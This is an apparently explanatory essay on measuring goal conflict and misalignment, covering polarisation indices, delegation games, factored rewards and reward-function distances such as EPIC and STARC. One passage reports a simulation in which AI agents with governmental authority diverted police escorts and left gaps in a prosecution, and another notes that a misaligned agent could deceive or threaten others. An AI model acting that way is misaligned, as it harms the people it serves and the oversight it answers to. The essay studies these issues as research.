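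The 0.11 also depends on how penalties are converted into weights. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* uses a different formula, in which the coefficient for hitting a pedestrian is 1.0. Using the new coefficients directly as weights would raise the 0.11 to 0.14, even though a first collision with a pedestrian still halves the driving score.

As in the cooperative, indifference lowers the score, but here it could be fatal. If the car didn't care at all whether it hit pedestrians, the overall score for an even mix would fall from 0.11 to 0.06, so the more dangerous car would get the better score.

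### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a simulation model by checking that the program does what its designers intended, and validate it by checking the model against the world. An early tutorial by Sargent defines validation as showing that a model is accurate enough for its intended application. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) also discusses conceptual validity (whether the model's assumptions are reasonable) and data validity (whether its inputs are sound).

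Kierans and colleagues write that their simulations "validate key properties" of the model, though in Sargent's terms this is verification. The case studies are closer to a check of conceptual validity, since they test whether the model can represent a situation readers will recognise. The shopping case passes reasonably well, but the driving case needs an exception to one of the model's rules. Neither case study compares a score with anything the researchers measured separately.

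How much validation a model needs depends partly on its purpose (Graebner 2018, *How to Relate Models to Reality*). A model that only helps people think clearly about whose goals conflict may need very little. But Kierans and colleagues claim that theirs has "explanatory power" for real settings that mix humans and AI systems. Seselja argues that, without validation, highly idealised simulations of agents can explain only how something might happen, under conditions that remain unclear. The simulations of the population model explain even less, because their agents show no behaviour that needs explaining.

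Gao, Paulissen and colleagues (2020) ran an independent test in the same driving simulator. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, they devised a score from 0 to 100 for driving quality and compared it with the ratings that human evaluators gave to 30 drivers in 6 towns. The ratings were not an input to the score, so the two could have disagreed. Their correlation was 0.96 when good and bad drivers were easy to tell apart and 0.82 when they were not. Even the lower figure was slightly better than the evaluators' agreement with one another.

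A similar test of the population model could use several dozen housing cooperatives. Researchers would ask residents what they want and how much they care, have outsiders judge how compatible the goals are, and calculate each cooperative's score. They would separately ask residents how much their neighbours' plans interfere with their own. Counting complaints or postponed votes would also be worthwhile, as a separate test of whether the score predicts conflict in residents' behaviour.

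The test should include cases where the formula makes a surprising prediction. For example, it scores five equal groups higher than two, so if residents reported more obstruction in cooperatives with two equal groups than in those with five, that would count against the formula. The researchers should also try a cruder measure, such as the share of residents outside the largest group. If it matched the residents' reports as well as the formula did, the weights and conflict values would not be worth collecting.

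As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the model in this way or applied it to data from outside the original paper. Kierans's list of publications, which seems to date from 2025, includes no follow-up.

Kierans and colleagues proposed starting with two tools developed at DeepMind. Melting Pot is a collection of games for testing how AI agents behave in groups, and Concordia simulates societies of characters that language models control. No one has published a use of the score in either.

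Concordia simulations can produce the kind of events needed for a test. *Emerging misalignment in multi-agent governance simulations* describes two Concordia simulations of AI agents with governmental authority. In one episode, a leaked recording set off protests that blocked investigators from reaching evidence at a port. The simulated National Police then moved escort teams from evidence collection to crowd control, which left gaps in the prosecutors' case. Researchers could score the agents' goals before a run begins and check whether higher scores precede more obstruction. They could also repeat the run many times with different goals, which they could not do with a real housing cooperative.

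## What does an average over pairs of agents leave out?

The population model ranks five equal groups with exclusive goals as more misaligned than two such groups. Economists have tested a similar ranking of countries by their ethnic groups against the occurrence of civil war, and their results suggest that two large groups are often more dangerous than many small ones. An average over pairs also doesn't show whether the same people oppose each other on every issue, and the population model's scale cannot represent goals that help each other.

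### Two large groups or ten small ones

In 1994 the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray argued that social tension has two ingredients. People feel alienated from members of other groups, and they identify with their own group, more strongly if it is large. Their measure of polarisation multiplies the two:

P = k Σᵢ Σⱼ nᵢ¹⁺ᵃ nⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here nᵢ and nⱼ are two groups' shares of the population, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the groups, and k sets the scale. The exponent *a*, which lies between 0 and about 1.6, determines how much identification matters. If *a* were 0, the formula would give the Gini index of inequality, or fractionalisation if all groups were equally far apart. *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization* (Esteban and Ray, 2009) fixes *a* at 1 by also requiring that polarisation never fall when people move from a tiny group to a bigger one that is just as opposed to the largest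 group.

Distances between ethnic or religious groups are hard to measure, so Marta Reynal-Querol proposed a simpler index in 2002. It treats all groups as equally far apart and sets *a* to 1 and k to 4, so that the result runs from 0 to 1. If p is each group's share of the population, the index is

4 × the sum of p²(1 − p)

In a large population, a member of a group with share p has allies making up a share p and opponents making up a share 1 − p. Fractionalisation is the average of 1 − p over everyone. Averaging p(1 − p) instead gives a quarter of Reynal-Querol's index. This second average, the sum of p²(1 − p) over all groups, is the chance that, of three random people, the first two belong to the same group and the third to another. Fractionalisation depends only on pairs of people, so it doesn't measure whether an opponent has allies.

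| Number of equal groups | Fractionalisation | Reynal-Querol's index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

Real countries differ in the same way. *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars* (Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2005) puts Guatemala's population at 55% Ladino, 42% Maya and 3% other groups. Its fractionalisation is 0.52, but its polarisation is 0.96. Côte d'Ivoire, with many smaller groups, has a fractionalisation of 0.87 and a polarisation of 0.43.

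Measuring polarisation in the housing cooperative would require no new information. With five gardeners, three playground supporters and two AI agents that want parking, Reynal-Querol's index is 0.88 if the goals are mutually exclusive. If the garden and the playground can partly share the plot, the conflict value of 0.4 between those two goals can serve as the distance between the groups, and polarisation falls to 0.59.

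### What are the groups fighting over?

Ten heirs who each want an entire estate have a polarisation of only 0.36, because none of them has an ally. Yet their goals seem to conflict substantially. Esteban and Ray (2009) use a model to explain when each index better predicts how hard groups will fight.

In the model, groups compete for a prize that is partly public and partly private. Everyone in the winning group enjoys the whole of the public part, which could be political power or religious dominance. They have to divide the private part, such as oil revenue, among themselves. Each person chooses how much effort to spend on the conflict, and a group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. In a large population, the cost of this effort per person is approximately

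cohesion × [λP + (1 − λ)F]

where λ is the public share of the prize, P is polarisation with k and *a* both set to 1, and F is fractionalisation. Cohesion runs from 0, if people consider only their own gain, to 1, if they act for their whole group.

The formula depends on how a group's size affects what it stands to win. A private prize has the same total value to any group, since a smaller group divides it into larger shares, but a public prize is worth more in total to a larger group because more people enjoy it.

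Suppose one society has two equal-sized groups and another has ten, and all groups are equally far apart and equally cohesive. P is 0.25 with two groups and 0.09 with ten, so conflict over a purely public prize is almost three times as intense in the two-group society. F is 0.5 with two groups and 0.9 with ten, so conflict over a purely private prize is 1.8 times as intense in the ten-group society. Conflict is equally intense in both societies when the prize is about 71% public.

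The formula is approximate because it assumes that each group's chance of winning equals its share of the population. This assumption holds when groups are the same size and equally far apart. Esteban and Ray simulated societies with five groups of random sizes and found that the approximation stayed close to the exact answer.

### Evidence from civil wars

In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), Fearon and Laitin disputed the common view that ethnic and religious antagonism is the root cause of most civil wars. They and others had found no significant link between fractionalisation and war. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol suspected that researchers were using the wrong index.

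They studied 138 countries from 1960 to 1999, divided into five-year periods, and recorded whether each country had a civil war in each period. To count as a civil war, a conflict had to involve the government and cause at least 25 battle deaths a year and 1,000 overall. They controlled for income, population, commodity exports, terrain and democracy.

When Montalvo and Reynal-Querol tested the indices separately, polarisation predicted civil war and fractionalisation fell just short of statistical significance. When they included both, the coefficient for fractionalisation dropped from 1.19 to 0.17, while the coefficient for polarisation changed little, from 2.37 to 2.28. They estimate that raising a country's polarisation from the average of 0.51 to Guinea's 0.84 would almost double its probability of civil war.

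Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, extended the period to 2008 and counted any internal conflict that killed at least 25 people in a year. They also replaced Reynal-Querol's equal distances with distances between languages. In their data, both indices predicted conflict. Moving a country from the 20th to the 80th percentile of polarisation, with the other variables at their averages, raised the probability of conflict from about 13% to 29%. The same move in fractionalisation raised it from 12% to 25%.

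They then tested whether the effect of each index depended on the prize. They used oil reserves to represent private prizes and autocratic government to represent public ones, since taking power is worth more when rulers face few constraints. As the theory predicts, polarisation mattered more where the prize was more public, and fractionalisation where it was more private. Once the model included these interactions, neither index was significant by itself.

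This is better evidence than any simulation of the population model, because the number of deaths was not an input to the indices. But it is evidence about conflictful behaviour. Neither study measured goals, and both used ethnicity as a stand-in for them. The studies show that the sizes of opposing groups help predict violence, but they don't show how well either index measures goal conflict.

The results also depend on how researchers define groups. Esteban and colleagues repeated their analysis counting every language listed in Ethnologue as a separate group, which raised Mexico's total from 4 groups to 291. Polarisation based on language distances still predicted conflict, but fractionalisation and a version of Reynal-Querol's index did not. Those two indices treat all groups as equally different, which works poorly when many of the differences are trivial.

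But using distances also requires choosing an exponent for the distance formula. Spanish and Basque are unrelated, so their distance is 1. Spanish and Catalan share seven branches of a language tree that has up to 15 levels. Their distance is 0.04 with the exponent that Esteban and colleagues preferred and 0.32 with the exponent in an earlier version of the formula. The choice made little difference to the model's fit when they used broad ethnic groups, but it mattered a great deal when they used Ethnologue's languages.

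Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's finding was weaker in some samples. When they left out sub-Saharan Africa and included both indices, polarisation was no longer significant. They attributed this to fractionalisation, which was not significant either and made the estimate for polarisation less precise. When they also left out fractionalisation, polarisation remained significant. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also means that they could not clearly separate the effects of the two indices using the remaining countries.

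Both studies mainly predict whether a conflict is under way, which mixes the causes of wars with the reasons they last. A 30-year war can count as a conflict in six periods. Esteban and colleagues therefore also looked at outbreaks of conflict after at least two, five or eight years of peace. Polarisation still predicted them, while the effect of fractionalisation was smaller and mostly not significant. The theory does not explain this result, because it assumes that fighting has already begun. Esteban and Ray point out that the expected cost of open conflict may deter groups from starting one. A polarised society could therefore stay peaceful because a war would be so destructive.

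Much besides polarisation and fractionalisation affects whether a country has conflict. Belgium's polarisation is 0.87 on Reynal-Querol's index, yet Esteban and colleagues record no conflict there between 1960 and 2008. China and Haiti had conflicts despite low polarisation and fractionalisation. Because researchers can't randomly assign ethnic groups to countries, other differences between countries could explain part of the pattern. Past conflict may also have shaped which ethnic divisions people now recognise.

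### Camps and crossing divisions

Suppose half the residents of a large cooperative want a garden and half want a playground, while half want to allow pets and half want to ban them. In one version, all the garden supporters want to allow pets and all the playground supporters want to ban them. In another, the garden supporters and the playground supporters are each evenly split over pets.

| Pairs of residents | Two camps | Crossing divisions |
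|---|---|---|
| Opposed on both issues | 50% | 25% |
| Opposed on one issue | 0% | 50% |
| Opposed on neither | 50% | 25% |
| **Average conflict** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

If people form two solid camps, a garden supporter disagrees with every playground supporter on every issue. If the divisions cross, the garden supporter agrees with half of them about pets and may need their votes. The difference grows with the number of issues. With ten evenly split issues, half of all pairs disagree about all ten if there are two solid camps. If the splits are independent, only one pair in 1,024 disagrees about all ten.

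Esteban and colleagues quote the political scientist Donald Horowitz, who made a similar point about societies. He argued that a society with few groupings has fewer divisions, but each one runs through the whole society.

To reveal the camps, a polarisation index has to group residents by their whole set of goals, because measuring each issue separately would give 1 for both issues in both versions. If the distance between two groups is the share of issues on which they differ, polarisation is 1 for the camps and 0.5 for the crossing divisions. The population model already records which agent holds which goal in each area, but averaging discards the link between an agent's goals in different areas.

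Researchers in computational social choice, who study voting with the tools of computer science, have run into the same problem. A standard index of agreement measures how lopsided voters' preferences are between each pair of candidates. It is 1 if all voters rank the candidates identically and 0 if every pair of candidates splits the voters evenly. In *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023) note that some researchers had used 1 minus this index to measure diversity and others had used it to measure polarisation. They argue that this quantity measures disagreement rather than diversity or polarisation, because it is equally high for two opposed camps and for a population with every possible opinion.

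Their alternative first finds the single ranking with the smallest total distance to the votes, where distance is the number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn one ranking into another. It then finds the two rankings that give the smallest total when each vote is measured against the nearer one. If the second total is much smaller than the first, the voters form two camps.

Suppose six residents rank a garden, a playground and parking. In the first case, three of them share one ranking and the other three have its reverse. In the second, each resident has a different one of the six possible rankings. Every pair of options splits the residents three to three in both cases, so agreement is 0. The total distance from the residents' rankings to the best single ranking is also 9 in both cases. If each resident is instead compared with the closer of the best two rankings, the total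 falls to 0 in the first case but only to 4 in the second.

| | Two opposed camps | Six different rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Polarisation | 1 | 0.56 |
| Diversity | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Polarisation here is the reduction in distance divided by 9, the largest possible reduction. Diversity also counts the distance that remains with three or more rankings, giving each further ranking less weight. The second case still has some polarisation because it includes the reverse of every ranking in it. Its polarisation seems to approach 0 as the number of candidates grows. Finding the best rankings is easy with three candidates but impractical with many, so Faliszewski and colleagues use approximations.

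*Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to votes in which people approve or disapprove of each candidate. It compared two equal parties, each approving only its own candidates, with voters who toss a coin for each candidate. Four of the six agreement indices were 0 for the parties and at most 0.10 for the coin-tossers. All three polarisation indices were 1 for the parties and between 0.05 and 0.18 for the coin-tossers.

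The same study shows that measured agreement depends heavily on what counts as an issue. When each of 60 voters approved only their own candidate, one agreement index was 0.97, because nearly everyone disapproved of any given candidate, while three other indices were 0. The population model has the same ambiguity. Its misalignment score is 1 if the choice of candidate is one problem area with 60 exclusive goals, but 0.03 if each candidate is a separate area in which voters want either a yes or a no.

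### Goals that help each other

Some residents might want beehives on the plot instead of a playground. Bees pollinate vegetables and feed on their flowers, so the two goals help each other. In the population model their conflict value is 0, the same as for a garden and a noticeboard, which don't affect each other. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such synergies. Their model therefore doesn't include the distinction Chin and colleagues make between aligned and irrelevant goals.

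Conflict values could instead go down to −1 for goals that fully support each other, like a correlation between payoffs with its sign reversed, but then support between some agents can cancel conflict between others. Suppose the cooperative has four gardeners, four beekeepers and two AI agents that want parking. The 16 pairs of a gardener and a beekeeper each contribute −1, and the 16 pairs of an AI agent and a resident each contribute 1. The average is 0, the same as if no agent's goal affected another's. Reporting total support and total conflict separately would avoid this.

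Helpful goals can also change who counts as an ally. Polarisation is 0.38 if the gardeners and beekeepers remain separate groups that do not conflict, but it rises to 0.64 if they join forces against parking as a single camp of eight. The original conflict values do not determine which figure is more realistic, because they would be the same if the gardeners and beekeepers had no reason to cooperate.

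### When is one average enough?

An average over pairs is enough if the cooperative wants to know how often two residents, paired at random to share a storage shed, will have incompatible plans for it. The number of allies each resident has elsewhere doesn't affect whether their plans conflict. The average also works well in Esteban and Ray's model when the prize is entirely private and the groups are equally cohesive.

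The average also loses little when a large population has only one issue and two exclusive goals that everyone cares about equally. Reynal-Querol's index is then twice the fractionalisation, so the two measures rank populations identically. With a third goal or a second issue, populations with the same average can differ in ways that matter to anyone trying to build a majority or prevent a split.

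In those cases, along with the average, the cooperative could report polarisation across whole sets of goals and the share of pairs who disagree about everything. It already has the information to calculate both, but it would have to ask the gardeners about the bees to find out which goals help each other.

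## How is misalignment measured when agents act for other people?

The housing cooperative's two AI agents are supposed to work for the residents, but the population model treats them as two more members with their own goals. Sourbut and colleagues instead study delegation games, in which each agent acts for one principal. An agent may fail to do what its principal wants, which they call a control problem. Agents may also work badly together even if each serves its principal faithfully, which is a cooperation problem. Either problem can come from misaligned preferences or a lack of capability, so there are four things to measure.

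### Two cars and two roads

Two self-driving cars each carry one passenger, and each can take the motorway or the beach road. A car gets 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road. If both cars choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The passengers value the roads differently.

| First car, second car | Cars' utilities | Passengers' utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
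| Motorway, beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach, beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whichever road the other takes, so both take it and the passengers average 2.5. Both passengers would most like the first car to take the beach road and the second to take the motorway, which would give them an average of 5.

Better cooperation between the cars might not help the passengers. If the cars split up, they average 4, the most they can get, no matter which one takes the beach road. But the passengers average 5 if the first car takes it and 3 if the second does.

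### Does each car want what its passenger wants?

Sourbut and colleagues normalise utilities so that differences of scale don't affect the comparison. In their worked example, they first subtract the midpoint between each player's highest and lowest utility, which is 3 for all four players. (Their appendix misprints the midpoint as half the range, but its figures are right.) They then divide by the largest remaining value, *m*, which represents the strength of the player's preferences. It is 3 for both cars and the second passenger, and 1 for the first passenger.

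| First car, second car | First car | First passenger | Second car | Second passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Motorway, beach | 1 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Beach, motorway | −0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beach, beach | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The individual alignment of an agent with its principal is

IA = 1 − ½ × (distance between their normalised utilities)

where the distance in this example is the largest gap in any row. The first car and its passenger differ most when the first car takes the beach road and the second the motorway. The gap is 1.33, so their alignment is 0.33. The largest gap for the second pair is 0.33, so their alignment is 0.83.

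The scores correctly show that the first car is the one to fix. If the first car alone adopted its passenger's utilities, it would take the beach road while the second stayed on the motorway, and both passengers would get their favourite outcome. If the second car alone did so, the first would stay on the motorway and the passengers would average at most 3.

Using the largest gap keeps the arithmetic simple, but it breaks the rule that only exactly opposite preferences should score 0. With three outcomes, for example, the normalised utilities (−1, 0, 1) are as far from (1, 1, −1) as from their true opposite, (1, 0, −1). In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues therefore subtract the mean instead of the midpoint and use ordinary Euclidean distance. The cars' scores become 0.24 and 0.90, and the formula becomes

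IA = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the payoff correlation between agent and principal. An agent whose preferences are unrelated to its principal's scores 0.29, so a score of 0.5 is better than it looks.

### Do the cars agree with each other?

Collective alignment (CA) compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the group's welfare. Its utility is the sum of everyone's utilities, each with its midpoint subtracted, divided by the sum of the agents' preference strengths. For the two cars, it is 0 if both take the motorway, 0.33 if they split up and −1 if both take the beach road. Each car is 0.67 away from the imaginary agent. CA is 1 minus the average of these distances, weighted by preference strength, so the cars score 0.33.

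The same calculation gives the passengers 0.63. The cars are therefore more at odds with each other than the people inside them are.

### How well do they play?

Individual capability (IC) measures how well an agent pursues its own utility, given what the others do. Like Kosoy's coefficient, it places the agent's result between the worst and best available, but it scores results by the agent's own utility. If the second car is on the motorway, the first can get a utility of 3 on the motorway or 2 by the beach. If the first car makes the better choice nine times in ten, it averages 2.9 and its capability is 0.9.

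Collective capability (CC) measures how far the agents improve on what they would get by acting selfishly. After accounting for their individual mistakes, a score of 0 guarantees them no more than the worst equilibrium, and a score of 1 means they do as well together as possible. The cars' only equilibrium gives them an average of 3 and their best possible average is 4, so a CC of 0.5 guarantees them 3.5.

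The passengers' share of that improvement depends on which car takes the beach road more often. Suppose the cars choose at random, independently of each other, and average exactly 3.5. The passengers then average between 3.75 and 4.56 if the first car takes the beach road more often, but only about 2.8 if the second does.

### How much can the principals lose?

The main theorem in the paper limits the principals' loss, which is the difference between their best possible average welfare, ŵ\*, and what they actually get, ŵ:

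ŵ\* − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + R

Hats mark quantities that belong to the principals, and n is the number of principals. The first term is the misalignment between agents and principals, weighted by how strongly each principal feels. K depends on how distance is measured, and it equals 1 when distance is measured as the largest gap.

The square brackets contain the agents' own losses. The agents' average welfare is w\* at best, w₀ in the worst equilibrium and w_ε in the worst outcome that their individual mistakes allow. The first part of the bracket is the welfare they lose through mistakes, and the second is the welfare they lose by failing to cooperate. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'.

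The remainder, R, covers cases in which the agents give the principals' interests the wrong relative weights. Suppose Ann gains 1 from an early meeting and Ben gains 2 from a late one. Ann's digital assistant records her gain as 10, while Ben's records his as 2. Both assistants are perfectly aligned with their principals, because only the scale of the utilities has changed. But if they cooperate to maximize the total recorded gain, they will choose the early meeting, which gives Ann and Ben an average of 0.5 instead of 1. R is zero if all the agents scale their principals' preferences by the same factor.

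For the two cars on the motorway, the misalignment term is 2.33 and the rest comes to 1.33, so the theorem limits the passengers' loss to 3.67. They actually lose 2.5. Even if both cars took the beach road, the worst outcome for the passengers, the loss would be only 3.5, so the limit excludes no possible outcome in this example. The theorem is more useful for showing which kinds of failure contribute to the loss than for predicting its size.

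A second bound concerns the gap between the individual bests and the best total that appeared in Bill and Rose's game. Expressed as averages, these are the ideal welfare, w⁺, and w\*:

w⁺ − w\* ≤ (K Σ mᵢ / n)(1 − CA)

For the cars, the gap is 6 − 4 = 2, which equals the bound. For the passengers, the gap is 0 because they have the same favourite outcome, but the bound is 0.75.

### Perfect control and near-perfect alignment can still fail

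Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals can end up with almost nothing even when they control every agent perfectly. In their example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, each principal gets 0.99 if both agents cooperate and 0.01 if both defect. If only one agent defects, its principal gets 1 and the other principal gets 0. Agents that share their principals' preferences exactly and never make a mistake will both defect. The principals then lose 98% of the range between the worst and best payoffs, and more faithful agents would not reduce this loss.

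Collective alignment in that game is only 0.29, but agents with more similar preferences may also reach an equilibrium that is worse for both than another outcome. In the Traveller's Dilemma, an airline has lost two travellers' identical suitcases and asks each to name a value between $2 and $100. It pays both travellers the lower claim. If the claims differ, it adds $2 for whoever claimed less and subtracts $2 for the other. If both claim $100, one of them can get $101 by claiming $99 instead. The other then does better by claiming $98, and so on until both claim $2, which is the only equilibrium.

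The travellers' interests are nearly identical, because their payoffs never differ by more than $4.

| Highest claim allowed | Collective alignment | Share of the payoff range lost in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.92 | 97% |
| $1,000 | 0.99 | 99.7% |

As the maximum claim rises, collective alignment and the share lost both approach 1. This is consistent with the second bound, which guarantees only that an outcome close to everyone's ideal exists. Whether the agents reach it depends on their collective capability.

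Individual mistakes can do just as much harm. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game whose only equilibrium is ideal for everyone, but in which agents that fall slightly short of their best replies can end up close to the worst outcome. Small mistakes do less harm in many other games, so the risk has to be assessed for each game.

### Random games

Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games with about ten outcomes each to see how the four measures affect principals in less contrived cases. They varied one measure at a time from 0 to 1 and held the others at 0.9, with 25 games at each step. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in such small games. Low collective alignment also limited how well the principals could do even when everything else was favourable.

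The researchers identified the outcomes that were consistent with the chosen capabilities and averaged the principals' welfare over them, without having any agents play these games. The experiment therefore shows how the definitions relate to each other in typical random games, but it doesn't test how real AI systems would behave. The pattern was similar in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the bounds were looser.

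A second experiment tested whether an observer could estimate the measures from a sample of outcomes, using 100 random games with up to 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because the observer only has to compare utilities over the sampled outcomes. Estimating capability requires knowing what else the agents could have achieved, which agents of fixed ability may never reveal. The observer also needs to see the agents acting alone and, separately, acting together.

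Even then, the method gives only an upper limit. For collective capability, this limit is the lowest average welfare observed divided by the highest, if no utility is negative. If the cars had no collective capability but made no individual mistakes, their average welfare could be anywhere from 3 to 4, so the estimated limit would be 0.75 even though the true value is 0. Adding 10 to every utility would raise the limit to 0.93 without changing the game in any important way.

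The experiment also assumes that the observer sees the utilities of both agents and principals for each sampled outcome. An observer who sees only behaviour must first infer those utilities, which makes the task harder.

Principals in these games are passive, but a real passenger might lie to her car to get a better result. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) lets each principal choose which preferences to report to a proxy that acts for them. The temptation to lie depends on how far the action of a truthfully informed proxy falls short of the best action that another report would have produced, so better actions that no report could produce are irrelevant. In 60,000 random games, the average shortfall was 1.64 when measured against all actions, but 1.17 when measured against only those that some report could produce. If a principal lies, her agent can be perfectly aligned with the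 preferences she reported but poorly aligned with her real ones.

### Does helping yourself help the group?

Another way to score an agent is to change its action, keep everyone else's the same, and compare the effects on the agent's private reward and the reward of the whole system. Wolpert and Tumer, in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, call the private reward factored if the two rewards move in the same direction for every such change. The degree of factoredness is the share of changes for which they do.

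The system reward here is the passengers' average. If the second car is on the motorway, the first car loses 1 by moving to the beach road, while the passengers' average rises from 2.5 to 5. If the second car is on the beach road, the same move makes both the first car and the passengers worse off. The second car's choices follow the same pattern, so each car's degree of factoredness is 50%. In Bill and Rose's original game, the degree of factoredness is 0%, because keeping a cap always raises the keeper's utility and lowers the average.

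Full factoredness guarantees that an agent never improves its own reward at the system's expense. *COSAC* (2026), which studies teams whose members act in sequence, concludes that each agent can then safely pursue its own reward instead of the team's. In equilibrium, therefore, no agent could improve the system's reward by changing its action alone, but several agents changing together might. For example, two drivers meeting on a road might each receive a reward of 1 if both keep left, 2 if both keep right and 0 if they choose different sides. They can remain stuck on the left even though their rewards are identical.

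The simplest way to make rewards factored is to give every agent the system's own reward. But *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* points out that an agent may have difficulty learning from this reward. If 100 delivery drivers are all rewarded for the company's total deliveries, variation in the other 99 drivers' deliveries hides the effect of one driver's choices. Wolpert and Tumer call a reward more learnable the more it depends on the agent's own actions, and they note that a reward generally can't be both perfectly learnable and perfectly factored.

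As a compromise, difference rewards subtract from the system's reward an amount that the agent cannot affect, such as what the other 99 drivers would have delivered without her. This amount cancels when we compare two of the agent's actions. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains that every reward of this form is factored, and that well-chosen ones are much easier to learn from.

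The same cancellation makes factoredness a poor measure of how far an agent shares the system's goals. In the adjusted caps game, adding amounts that depended only on the other player's choice turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a common-payoff game. If we take the adjusted payoff as the system's reward, Bill's original, selfish utility is fully factored. Yet his individual alignment with that reward, using Euclidean distance, is only 0.18, because he still wants Rose to give him her cap and the system's reward is highest when she keeps it. This low alignment doesn't matter if Bill can only decide about his own cap, but it would if he could also deceive or threaten Rose.

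*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) proposes a cruder comparison for language models that divide a task between them. Its "alignment factor" is the largest possible difference between the reward for the whole task and the average of the agents' own rewards. A small value means the separate rewards represent the task well, which affects how much data the agents need to learn. But adding 5 to every agent's reward could raise the factor from 0 to 5 without giving any agent a reason to act differently.

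### How far apart are two reward functions?

AI developers often have to compare the reward a system learned with the reward they intended. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each step, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. The system learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns a high total reward, called the return. Two reward functions that look quite different can favour the same policies.

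Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores some of these superficial differences. It first removes "potential shaping", such as a bonus that a cleaning robot gets for entering the kitchen and has to pay back when it leaves. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of steps, the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

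D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Apart from the removal of shaping, this measure equals 1 minus Sourbut and colleagues' individual alignment, calculated using Euclidean distance. The measure is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards.

Gleave and colleagues prove that if a system follows the best policy for the learned reward instead of the intended one, its loss in intended return is at most

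16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the size of the intended reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. K reflects how well the coverage distribution represents the steps that the two best policies take. The loss must therefore approach zero as the distance does, but the bound can be extremely loose. In a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, giving every step equal weight guarantees only that K is at most 40,000.

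The distance did better in practice than this suggests. Gleave and colleagues trained policies on several learned rewards in a simulated maze and measured their returns under the true reward, where returns closer to zero are better. They also built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near a distant spot, where it is larger than at the real goal.

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance, random steps | EPIC distance, expert's steps | EPIC distance, mixture | True return |
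|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Distance predicted performance well for the learned rewards, including in a second maze with the wall moved. But Mirage, which rewards a policy for going to the distant spot, seemed almost perfect when the coverage came from an expert, because the expert never goes near that spot.

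EPIC also gives no lower limit on the loss, so a large distance may be harmless. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances that give such a limit. STARC distances also ignore changes that move reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average, such as replacing a certain $1 with a one-in-ten chance of $10. They therefore depend on the environment, whereas EPIC can compare rewards without knowing where actions lead.

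A system that switches to a policy at least as good by the learned reward may still lose return by the intended reward. The largest possible loss, as a share of the range between the best and worst returns, is between L and U times the STARC distance, where L and U are positive constants. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. EPIC has no such guarantee because its bound depends on the size of the individual rewards, which can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same return.

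Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable version of STARC. In a larger environment with a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distance from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, they got 0.90 for two equivalent rewards, which should have scored 0, and 1.71 for opposites, which should have scored 2. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but the score of 0.90 did not reveal that the first two rewards were equivalent.

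*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 1 and gives a distance of about 0.5 between almost any two reward functions. With Euclidean distance, the figure should be about 0.71, as for EPIC. A distance of 0.7 therefore suggests that two rewards are unrelated rather than 30% aligned.

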